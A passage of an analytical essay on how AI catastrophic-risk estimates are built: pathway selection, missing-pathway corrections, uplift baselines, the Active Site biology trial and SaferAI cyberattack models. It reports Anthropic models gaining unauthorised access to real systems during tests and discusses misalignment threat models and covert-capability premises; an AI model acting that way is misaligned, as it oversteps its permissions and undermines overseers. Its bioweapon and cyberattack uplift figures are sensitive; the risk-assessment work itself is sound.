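A narrow scenario is easier to estimate because experts can picture it and data may exist for it, but it covers less of the total risk. Murray and colleagues considered modelling one typical computer network with an attack tree, a diagram of the sequences of steps by which an intruder might succeed. They modelled broad types of attack instead, because one network can't represent the variety of real ones, data on specific set-ups is sparse, and experts might never be able to supply all the probabilities the tree would need.

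Modelling only narrow scenarios can make a risk appear to be within a limit that it exceeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 50 expected deaths a year, the true risk is 100, and the analyst has time to model ten scenarios. Ten narrow scenarios might cover a fifth of the risk, each to within a factor of 1.5, which gives a total between 13 and 30. Ten broad scenarios might cover all of the risk, but only to within a factor of four, which gives a total between 25 and 400. The narrow estimate is entirely below the limit even though the true risk is twice the limit, and its tighter range also makes it look more rigorous.

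Narrow scenarios are better for deciding which step of an attack to defend against. Broad coverage of threat pathways matters more when checking whether risk is within a limit, because the limit applies to the total risk from all pathways.

How finely an analyst divides the pathways also affects how much risk is lost when small ones are dropped. Suppose an analyst drops every pathway below 5 expected deaths a year. Forty variants of an attack, each with 2 expected deaths a year, would all be dropped, which would remove 80 expected deaths a year from the estimate. If the analyst had grouped the same variants into four pathways of 20 expected deaths a year each, the estimate would have included all 80.

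### A record of the selection

Outsiders can judge a selection only if they can see what the analyst rejected. A defensible record lists every candidate pathway, gives the reason for each exclusion and puts a rough size on whatever the analyst excluded. Righetti's report contains much of what such a record needs:

| Candidate | Decision | Reason | Median expected deaths per year, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
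| Lone attackers, epidemic virus | Included | Very high potential death toll; AI has most room to help | 14,000 |
| The same, with AI help in finding a virus | Separate scenario | Assumes a further AI capability | About 36,000 more |
| States and larger groups | Excluded | Need separate analysis | No figure |
| Non-contagious agents such as anthrax | Excluded | Less likely to kill over 100,000 | No figure |

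Even order-of-magnitude estimates in the two empty rows would let a regulator judge whether the missing pathways account for a negligible share of the risk or most of it.

Anthropic's policy requires each risk report to state the criteria for choosing threat models and to describe the models chosen. It doesn't require the report to list the rejected candidates or estimate how large those threats are. With that information, readers could see whether cyberattacks failed the criteria for damage, likelihood or the role of AI.

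The record is also more convincing if the analyst completes it before computing any results. When a developer changes the scope later, readers can't tell from a one-line explanation whether the change corrected an error or removed an inconvenient finding. Anthropic could have settled this for its novel-weapons threshold by publishing its current models' ratings under both the old and new wording.

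## Allowing for pathways the model leaves out

If the estimate for each modelled pathway is right, their sum is a lower bound on total risk, because an omitted pathway can only add expected deaths. A sum of uplift estimates, which measure the increase in risk over the baseline, could be too high or too low, because AI might lower the risk on some omitted pathways, for example by helping defenders more than attackers.

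Nuclear safety analysts call doubt about what a model omits "completeness uncertainty". Widening the model's parameter ranges doesn't account for this uncertainty. Righetti drew new parameter values 100,000 times, but none of those draws includes an anthrax attack or a state weapons programme.

A developer who publishes the modelled sum as the whole risk is treating the risk from every missing pathway as zero. Suppose the modelled pathways come to 60 expected deaths a year. If they account for 80% of the risk, the total is 75. If they account for half, it is 120, and if they account for a fifth, it is 300. Few analysts would defend an estimate of zero for the missing pathways, but readers seldom challenge it because those pathways don't appear in the table of results.

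### The fault-tree experiment

Readers can't be relied on to correct for missing pathways themselves. A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when large parts of one are missing. They used a tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems".

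One group of students saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three of the six main branches. The instructions warned everyone that the listed categories probably didn't cover all possibilities, then asked them to divide 100 starting failures among the branches. Anyone who allowed for the gap would have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, including those of a repeat with professional mechanics:

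| Group | Branches removed | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | None | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | None | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column adds together the shares that the full-tree group gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". Students who saw a shortened tree gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches that remained. For example, the battery's share was 26% with the full tree and 43% with the first shortened tree.

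Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. The mechanics still gave that category less than half the share it should have had, despite an average of about 15 years' experience with cars. Nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

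In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. This result is closer to estimating AI risk, which has no fixed total, whereas the first task fixed the total at 100 failures. Leaving pathways out could therefore lower people's estimates of both the overall danger and the remainder.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the effect: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. The remedy depends on the reason. If causes don't come to mind, having people invent scenarios should help. If people trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters, outsiders should list the pathways before they see the developer's list.

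### When the argument itself may be wrong

A missing pathway is one of several ways in which the argument behind an estimate can fail. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument for it is sound. The full probability therefore has two parts:

$$p = (1 - f)\,m + f\,r$$

Here $m$ is the modelled risk, $f$ is the chance that the argument is flawed, and $r$ is the risk if it is.

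Suppose a developer's model gives a yearly risk of 0.01%, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.0099% (99% of 0.01%) and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.01% (1% of 1%). The total is about 0.02%, double the modelled figure.

The second term doesn't shrink when the modelled risk does. If new safeguards cut the modelled risk a hundredfold, to 0.0001%, the total only halves, to about 0.01%. A developer facing a limit of 0.005% couldn't meet it by improving the modelled figure alone, and would also have to make the argument more reliable. The correction matters most for very small estimates. If the modelled risk is 1%, the same allowance barely changes the total. An extreme example is a physicist's estimate, quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017),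 that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below $10^{-40}$. The chance of a mistake in the physics behind that estimate is far greater.

Ord and colleagues use retraction rates to judge whether a 1% chance of a flaw is reasonable. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. The paper divides flaws into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. Its example of a modelling error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a pathway involving one form of lithium, whose reactions turned out to supply most of the energy.

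The short record of arguments about AI risk isn't encouraging. By August 2026 Anthropic had raised two of the four risk grades it gave in February. It raised the grade for known chemical and biological weapons because of a flaw it had overlooked. Its bioweapon filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One overlooked flaw among four assessments is far too little evidence to estimate a rate, but it makes a 1% chance of a flaw look too low. With a 25% chance, the total in the worked example would be 0.26%, or 26 times the modelled risk.

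### Is the added term just invented?

This correction requires someone to make up both new figures. A developer who picks 1% for each adds 0.01 percentage points to the estimated risk, while one who picks 10% for each adds 1 percentage point. The model gives no basis for preferring either choice, so the correction itself introduces a large modelling degree of freedom.

A developer who leaves out the term for unmodelled pathways in effect sets it to zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on risk assessment in public life, argues that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement. They have no alternative when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

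Ord and colleagues also show how to use the formula without guessing the hardest figure, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They asked how low this chance would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. For illustration, they assumed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, 6.5 billion lives at stake, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument was flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument.

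The same approach works for an AI developer. Suppose the modelled risk is 0.01% a year and the limit is 0.015%. To keep the total within the limit, the risk given a flaw in the argument must be below about 0.5% if the chance of a flaw is 1%, and below 0.06% if the chance is 10%. The developer then has a specific claim to defend, and a regulator can find the defence inadequate without producing its own estimate.

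Another objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues reply that almost any other value is higher than an extremely low estimate. This reply works for an estimate of one in a billion, but much less well for one like Righetti's 1% a year. If his model is wrong because it overestimates how many people would attempt an attack, the true risk is below his estimate. Missing pathways, however, can only add to the total risk. For estimates of that size, it seems better to adjust upward for missing pathways and to let the range around the estimate reflect errors that could go either way.

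### Anthropic's covered and uncovered risk

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* treats missing pathways as a separate part of the risk, though it doesn't put a number on them. Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards fail to prevent, and splits it into three parts:

- covered risk, from misalignment that nobody intended and that causes harm through one of eight listed pathways, such as undermining safety research or government decisions
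- uncovered risk, from unintended misalignment that causes harm in any other way
- risk from misalignment that a person or an AI engineered deliberately

By definition, these parts don't overlap and leave nothing out. But the second part, the uncovered risk, still has to be estimated. Anthropic calls it low under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", essentially because it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and the eight pathways cover the possibilities it found.

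A developer that searched hard and found eight pathways should worry less about a ninth than one that listed the first eight that came to mind. But the fault-tree results suggest that people with a list in front of them underestimate what isn't on it, and here the same people wrote the list and judged what it left out. Mowshowitz cites recent failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Much of the harm, including damage to a training pipeline, was incidental, whereas Anthropic's threat model concerns intentional harm.

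Anthropic spends about 36 pages on the claims behind the covered part and about two on those behind the other two parts. It argues that the covered risk is "very low", then raises this one grade, to "low", to allow for increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz notes that the total could not have been below "low" anyway, since Anthropic grades the deliberately engineered part "low" by itself. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 0.5%, the three parts would add up to 1.1% before the increase for uncertainty, and 1.0% would come from the uncovered and engineered parts, whose claims get about two pages.

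Several independent arguments can make a conclusion more reliable, because it loses its support only if all of them fail. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. However, many of Anthropic's claims depend on the premise that its models lack strong covert capabilities, and according to Mowshowitz, the company accepts that those claims would fail if the premise were false. If two arguments depend on the same premise, and it has a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least 1 in 200.

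Outside reviewers could also look for missing pathways. METR reviewed Anthropic's misalignment section in October, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal risk report. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they are less likely to find a pathway that appears only in the company's other records.

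### Reserves, multipliers and stricter limits

The simplest remedy is to add a fixed reserve, such as 50 expected deaths a year, to the model's estimate. The second term in the formula from *Probing the Improbable* works similarly, because it doesn't depend on the modelled risk.

An analyst could instead multiply the modelled risk by a factor based on past surprises. In the car experiment, going by the full-tree group's answers, the two shortened trees still showed about 53% and 39% of the failures, so the right factors would have been 1.9 and 2.6. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, which the first search had missed and the company found after it began assembling records for METR. Going from three incidents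 to four implies a smaller factor of 1.3. A much wider search found no others of similar or worse severity.

Such factors are probably too low, because they are based only on gaps that somebody eventually found. A multiplier also does little when the modelled risk is tiny. For example, $10^{-40}$ multiplied by a thousand is still far smaller than the chance of a mistake.

A regulator could also leave the estimate unchanged and set a stricter limit for modelled risk, for example 50 expected deaths a year when the limit on total risk is 100. The same models would pass under this limit as with a reserve of 50 or a multiplier of two. But the regulator sets the limit, whereas a developer that produces its own estimate will normally choose the reserve or multiplier as well.

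All three remedies can reward a developer for leaving a pathway out of its model. A developer with a modelled risk of 60 would fail under any of them, but if it dropped a pathway that contributes 25, its modelled risk would be 35 and it would pass. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer to add the risk of any dropped pathway to the reserve. The reserve would then rise from 50 to 75, and the total would stay at 110. This works only for pathways that the developer has identified and whose risk it has roughly estimated.

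### Inventing scenarios and pricing them

Developers and regulators can also try to identify more of the missing pathways. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the process would repeat.

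Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts relying on the historical record can price only the first kind. Each round of scenario writing moves some events from the third group to the second, where an underwriter can price them. Carpenter and colleagues model this process mathematically and find that, under assumptions about the cost of writing and assessing scenarios, it gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than the historical record alone.

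Their precedent is terrorism insurance. Through one programme, the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. Insurers in that exercise estimate only the losses, whereas underwriters of AI catastrophes would also have to estimate how likely each one is, with no history of similar events to go by.

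Vivid stories could push estimates too high. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a cause more weight when a fault tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Twenty variations on one plot might therefore get more weight than the plot deserves. This is one reason to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. They expect the pricing step to curb excessive pessimism by limiting how much probability an implausible story can receive.

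Repeated rounds would also give some evidence about how much is still missing. If three rounds added 40, 20 and 10 expected deaths a year, and each later round added half as much as the one before, all the later rounds together would add another 10. But the writers might share a blind spot, and the additions would then shrink while a large risk was still missing. Bringing in new writers for each round would help.

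A developer has little reason to search for new pathways if each one it finds raises its estimate. A regulator could reduce this problem by letting the developer deduct the risk from newly modelled pathways from its reserve. If a developer with a modelled risk of 40 and a reserve of 50 found pathways that added 20, its modelled risk would rise to 60, its reserve would fall to 30 and its total would stay at 90. The total would rise only if the new pathways added more than 50.

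## Setting the baseline and measuring uplift

An analyst who has chosen the threat pathways next has to estimate what AI adds to each of them, and compared with what. Signature Science (2026), a company that designs uplift studies, quotes a definition from a paper led by the research organisation RAND: such studies measure AI's effect on human performance "relative to a status quo". At least three worlds could serve as the status quo:

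- no AI, meaning the world before attackers used it, which analysts usually reconstruct from old records
- internet search, meaning people today who have websites and videos but no language model
- the previous generation of AI, meaning people who already have last year's model

The first two differ because laboratory work has become easier for reasons unrelated to AI. Righetti notes that many claims about how hard it is to make a virus rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s. Protocols have since become simpler, and video tutorials are easy to find. A baseline built on the old cases would be too low, so the estimate of uplift from AI would be too high.

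Choosing the first or the third world as the baseline can change the result by half. In Righetti's published figures, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, an increase of 0.90 percentage points. If an earlier generation of AI had already raised the probability to 0.60%, the newest model would add only 0.45 points. The estimate of additional deaths would then fall from 12,000 a year to about 6,000, although the model would be no safer and the total risk would be the same.

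Both comparisons are useful. If last year's model will stay available regardless, withholding the new one prevents only the 0.45 points, so that is the relevant figure for the release decision. But if the same developer released last year's model, this comparison counts the risk from that earlier release as part of the baseline. A developer can also compare its model with its rivals' models, which is a question of how to divide the risk between them.

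### A baseline that moves with each release

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, compared with the developer's previous model. A developer then makes six releases that add 0.15 points each:

| Release | Yearly probability | Increase over previous model | Increase over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | | |
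| First | 0.30% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.45% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.60% | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Fourth | 0.75% | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Fifth | 0.90% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Sixth | 1.05% | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Every release passes, yet the risk ends up seven times as high as it began. With a fixed baseline, the developer would have had to stop after the first release. A limit on the ratio has the same weakness. If each release may multiply the risk by up to 1.5, six releases that each multiply it by 1.38 would all pass, and the risk would again end up about seven times as high.

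The result also depends on the release schedule. If the developer had made the same progress in four releases, each would have added 0.225 points and failed. Under a moving baseline, a developer can therefore pass by releasing more often in smaller steps, which it may already want to do for commercial reasons.

Fixing the baseline at a particular year solves this problem, but nobody can observe that year again. As time passes, the analyst has to guess more about which changes since then are due to AI. A limit on total risk is less sensitive to the choice of baseline, because the same total can be divided differently between baseline risk and uplift. For example, 0.15 plus 0.90 and 0.60 plus 0.45 both come to 1.05.

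### SaferAI's baseline and the missing failures

In SaferAI's cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues define the baseline as a world in which attackers have either no AI or an AI that can't solve even the easiest of the model's benchmark tasks. They base most of the numbers on statistics from roughly the previous two to three years, before criminals widely adopted AI. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline model, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes.

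Murray and colleagues support using these statistics by pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. That is still five of the 40 tasks, so the more recent records may include some AI-assisted attacks. Suppose recorded losses are $100 million a year, of which AI caused $10 million, and losses with today's AI are $150 million. The analyst would report an uplift of $50 million instead of the true $60 million.

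Records of failed attacks are even sparser, because successes are easier to observe. Righetti makes this point about a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It includes 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which 10 (21%) succeeded.

Unrecorded failures can greatly change the uplift, even though they don't change the number of successes in the baseline. Suppose the database records 10 successes and 38 failures, and AI would turn half of all failures into successes. The number of successes would rise to 29. If another 48 attempts had failed but gone unrecorded, it would rise to 53. An analyst who relied on the database would find a nearly threefold uplift when the true uplift was more than fivefold.

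### The Active Site trial

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI, withhold it from others and compare how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which the non-profit Active Site ran in a biology laboratory. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors.

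Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked without human guidance from late June to late August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease.

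The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

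The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion, because far fewer people succeeded than its designers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the other. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggested more uplift from AI. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight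 than the main measure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that there was probably no large effect but there were signs of a modest one.

The trial tested models from mid-2025. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The trial was already six months old when the paper came out in February 2026.

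### What later studies found

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a reanalysis of the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at DNA assembly, the one task in which the group with language models did worse. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which takes no manual skill.

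The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the hands-on work appeared to be the main obstacle. But many had requested several pieces, some of them wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues worked out from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

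They also found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and had handled badly written questions less well. If 41% of all 60 people who requested materials had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is probably too optimistic, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests that newer models could help novices considerably more, so an analyst shouldn't apply the 2025 result to newer models.

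Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience would do little to prevent it.

Studies of tasks done on a computer show much larger gains. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific and programming experience worked on longer coding tasks. Novices with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They still did worse than the models did alone, so they were not getting the full benefit of what the models could do.

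### Choices inside a trial

The designers of a trial have their own degrees of freedom. Most of Active Site's choices were reasonable, but other reasonable choices could have given a different result:

| Choice | What Active Site did | Likely effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Tested novices | Trained biologists might use advice better, or need it less |
| Time | Allowed eight weeks, or 156 hours | With longer, more people would finish in both groups |
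| Control group's tools | Blocked all AI, including summaries in search results | Giving the control group an older chatbot would probably shrink the gap |
| Model | Used mid-2025 models without safety classifiers | Newer models would probably widen the gap; safeguards would narrow it |
| Practice with AI | Gave everyone four hours of training | More practice might widen the gap |
| Materials | Supplied the laboratory and materials | Participants who had to find their own would succeed less often |

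A trial of novices doesn't show how much AI helps experts. Biology PhDs account for most of today's risk in Righetti's model, but his estimate that AI doubles their success rate is still a judgement. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start piloting trials with experts now.

The time limit also matters. Righetti uses survey medians to estimate that a STEM graduate's chance of making a virus is 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. He estimates that only about 8% of those who put in one month would continue for twelve, but people who work for at least a year still account for 63% of the predicted successes. An eight-week trial can't show how AI would affect them, though it may show whether AI helps the much larger number who would otherwise give up early.

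The result also depends on which participants the analysis includes. Among everyone who entered the trial, the difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who met the attendance requirement, the difference was significant (p = 0.025). A developer could therefore truthfully report either that AI made no significant difference to any task or that it significantly helped participants who completed the programme.

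Active Site registered its main measure before the trial began and its analysis plan before anyone knew which participants had used AI. After the trial, it lowered the standard for producing the virus fivefold because of limits on the materials it had supplied, but it did so before the researchers saw the results by group. Registration prevents an analyst from choosing a measure because of the result, though it can't show that the design was the right one for estimating risk.

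METR (2026) reports that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, but took a team of four people more than a year. GovAI would like a trial every six months, since long studies don't fit commercial release schedules. Until that happens, most developers deciding on a release will have only a trial of older models, or no trial at all.

### From a trial result to a change in risk

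Suppose a trial does find a clear effect, such as the ten-percentage-point gain in Righetti's "Lab Coach" threshold. In Active Site's internet group, 6.6% succeeded at the core tasks, so a ten-point gain would have meant 16.6%, or 2.5 times as many. An analyst could apply either the ten-point gain or the ratio to the graduates' 1% success rate. Adding ten points raises it to 11%, while multiplying by 2.5 raises it to only 2.5%.

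With everything else in Righetti's model unchanged, applying the trial result as a ratio raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.21%, while adding it as percentage points raises the probability to 0.47%. The second increase is more than six times as large as the first, though both use the same trial result. The ratio seems more natural if the trial was easier than real life for everyone, while adding the points makes more sense if most people in the real world fail because they lack advice that the AI would supply. The trial can't show which is the case, because everyone in it worked in the same well-equipped laboratory.

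The analyst also has to choose which result to use, and for whom. The next table applies five possible multipliers to the laboratory success rate in Righetti's model, first for STEM graduates only and then for all three groups:

| Reading of the evidence | Multiplier | Yearly probability, STEM graduates only | Yearly probability, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ratio for the core tasks | 0.79 | 0.16% | 0.13% |
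| No significant difference, so no effect | 1 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | 1.42 | 0.18% | 0.23% |
| Upper end of the 95% range | 2.62 | 0.21% | 0.42% |
| Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 | 0.26% | 0.67% |

The highest figure is hard to defend because it would mean that 83% of biology PhDs could make a virus. The second row is a common mistake, since a trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds can't establish that there was no effect. The third and fourth rows are more reasonable readings for a safety decision. Choosing between them matters about as much as deciding whether to apply them to PhDs.

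Other evidence on this step comes from asking people to estimate directly how a trial result would change catastrophic risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters and biology experts for the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The respondents' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded.

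So a fivefold gain in the laboratory became roughly a doubling of risk. Righetti's model gives a similar result: raising only the STEM graduates' success rate fivefold multiplies the total by about 1.8. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the two figures measure different things. For example, Parry and colleagues included accidents in professional laboratories, on which novices with chatbots would have little effect.

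### From a benchmark score to a change in risk

Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks for SaferAI's risk models. They wanted tests that were credible, realistic and not yet solved, with fixed scoring and tasks they could rank by difficulty. Most did not meet these criteria, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or used a language model to mark the answers. For the initial models, the team used only Cybench and BountyBench.

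They then matched each part of an attack to a benchmark, generally using Cybench for steps that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that exploit flaws in real systems. For steps that neither benchmark tests, such as deceiving people, they assumed that the scores still gave some indication of how much AI would help.

The estimates depend on the hardest task an AI can solve, so they also depend on how the tasks are ranked by difficulty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a Cybench task may take people a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. An AI that doesn't tire could solve such a task early and appear more capable than it is. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so a language model ranked the tasks in four ways, the team combined the rankings, and an expert checked part of the result.

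Biology benchmarks have a similar gap between their tasks and real laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argued that existing benchmarks, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work. A model that reads a published image correctly may still mislead a novice who shows it a blurred photograph of a failed experiment. An analyst who converts the benchmark score directly into laboratory success would then overestimate the uplift.

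## Breaking an attack into a chain of conditional steps

An attack succeeds only if several things go right for the attacker. Analysts usually estimate the probability of each and multiply. In Righetti's model, the chance that an attempt ends in an epidemic is the product of three figures, while SaferAI's models can have as many as 14 steps. The multiplication rests on the product rule:

$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})$$

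Here $s_1$ means that the first step succeeds, and the vertical bar means "given that". Each step's probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. The rule is exact for any set of steps, whether or not they are independent. Errors come from the probabilities people put into it and from their choice of steps.

Small differences in the probabilities assigned to each step compound quickly. If each step of a ten-step attack has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has a 35% chance. Lowering each step to 80% reduces that to 11%, less than a third as much.

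Dependence between steps can matter even more. Suppose six steps each succeed half the time. If they are independent, the attack succeeds 1.6% of the time. If they all succeed or fail together, perhaps because the attacker's skill determines every step, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. The first step then has a probability of 50%, and each later step has a probability of 100% given that the earlier ones succeeded. An analyst who instead uses 50% for all six steps has not conditioned on the earlier ones, and the resulting estimate is 32 times too low.

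Righetti's two figures for the operational success of less expert attackers, 26% and 50%, are a milder case. The higher figure accounts for the ability an attacker must already have shown by making a virus.

Alternative routes also raise the overall chance of success. If an attacker can try three independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one works is 27%, because all three fail only 73% of the time ($0.9^3$). If the same obstacle makes all three succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 10%. So assuming independence makes an estimate too low when necessary steps tend to succeed together, and too high when alternative routes tend to fail together.

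### SaferAI's rules for combining steps

SaferAI takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", or aims, and the techniques for achieving each. Murray and colleagues include a tactic in a model only if failing at it could make the attack fail. They treat every included tactic as necessary and assume that an attacker either fully succeeds at it or fails.

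Treating every step as necessary can make the estimate too low, because some steps improve an attacker's odds without being essential. If a model gives such a step a 70% chance of success, it cuts the estimate by 30%, although some attackers who failed at the step would have got through anyway. Scoring each step only as a success or a failure also ignores how well it went. An intruder who gets in but leaves identifying traces counts as a complete success, even though the later steps have become harder.

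Experts also give a single probability for each tactic, however often the attack uses it. Suppose an intruder has to move from one machine to another five times, with a 60% chance of success the first time and 95% each time after that, because the same method keeps working. The chance that all five moves succeed is 49%. An expert who thinks only of the first move would answer 60%, and one who assumes a 60% chance for every move would answer 8%.

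To save the experts' time, SaferAI didn't ask for new estimates of steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Its model of ransomware attacks on small firms still required 50 estimates from each expert. Leaving out one of the skipped steps makes little difference, since raising its success rate to 100% would increase the total by at most 18%. But if AI did this for four steps that started at 85%, the total would nearly double, and the model would not show the increase.

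When a tactic has several techniques, SaferAI combines them by one of three rules. With two independent techniques that work 30% and 40% of the time, the rules give:

| Rule | What it assumes | Chance that the tactic succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both techniques | 12% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 30% to 40%, depending on which one attackers pick |
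| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 58% |

The choice of rule can therefore change the result almost fivefold. To choose between CHOICE and OR, the modeller must judge whether a failed first try would alert the defenders, which probably varies by target.

Analysts can also add a "leak" to a step, which is the chance that it succeeds in a way nobody listed. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues set this to zero for simplicity, though they don't claim to have found every route. A zero leak can leave out routes within a step, just as a model can leave out whole pathways. With a 5% leak, a step with a 10% chance would rise to 14.5%.

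### Whether the previous step is enough

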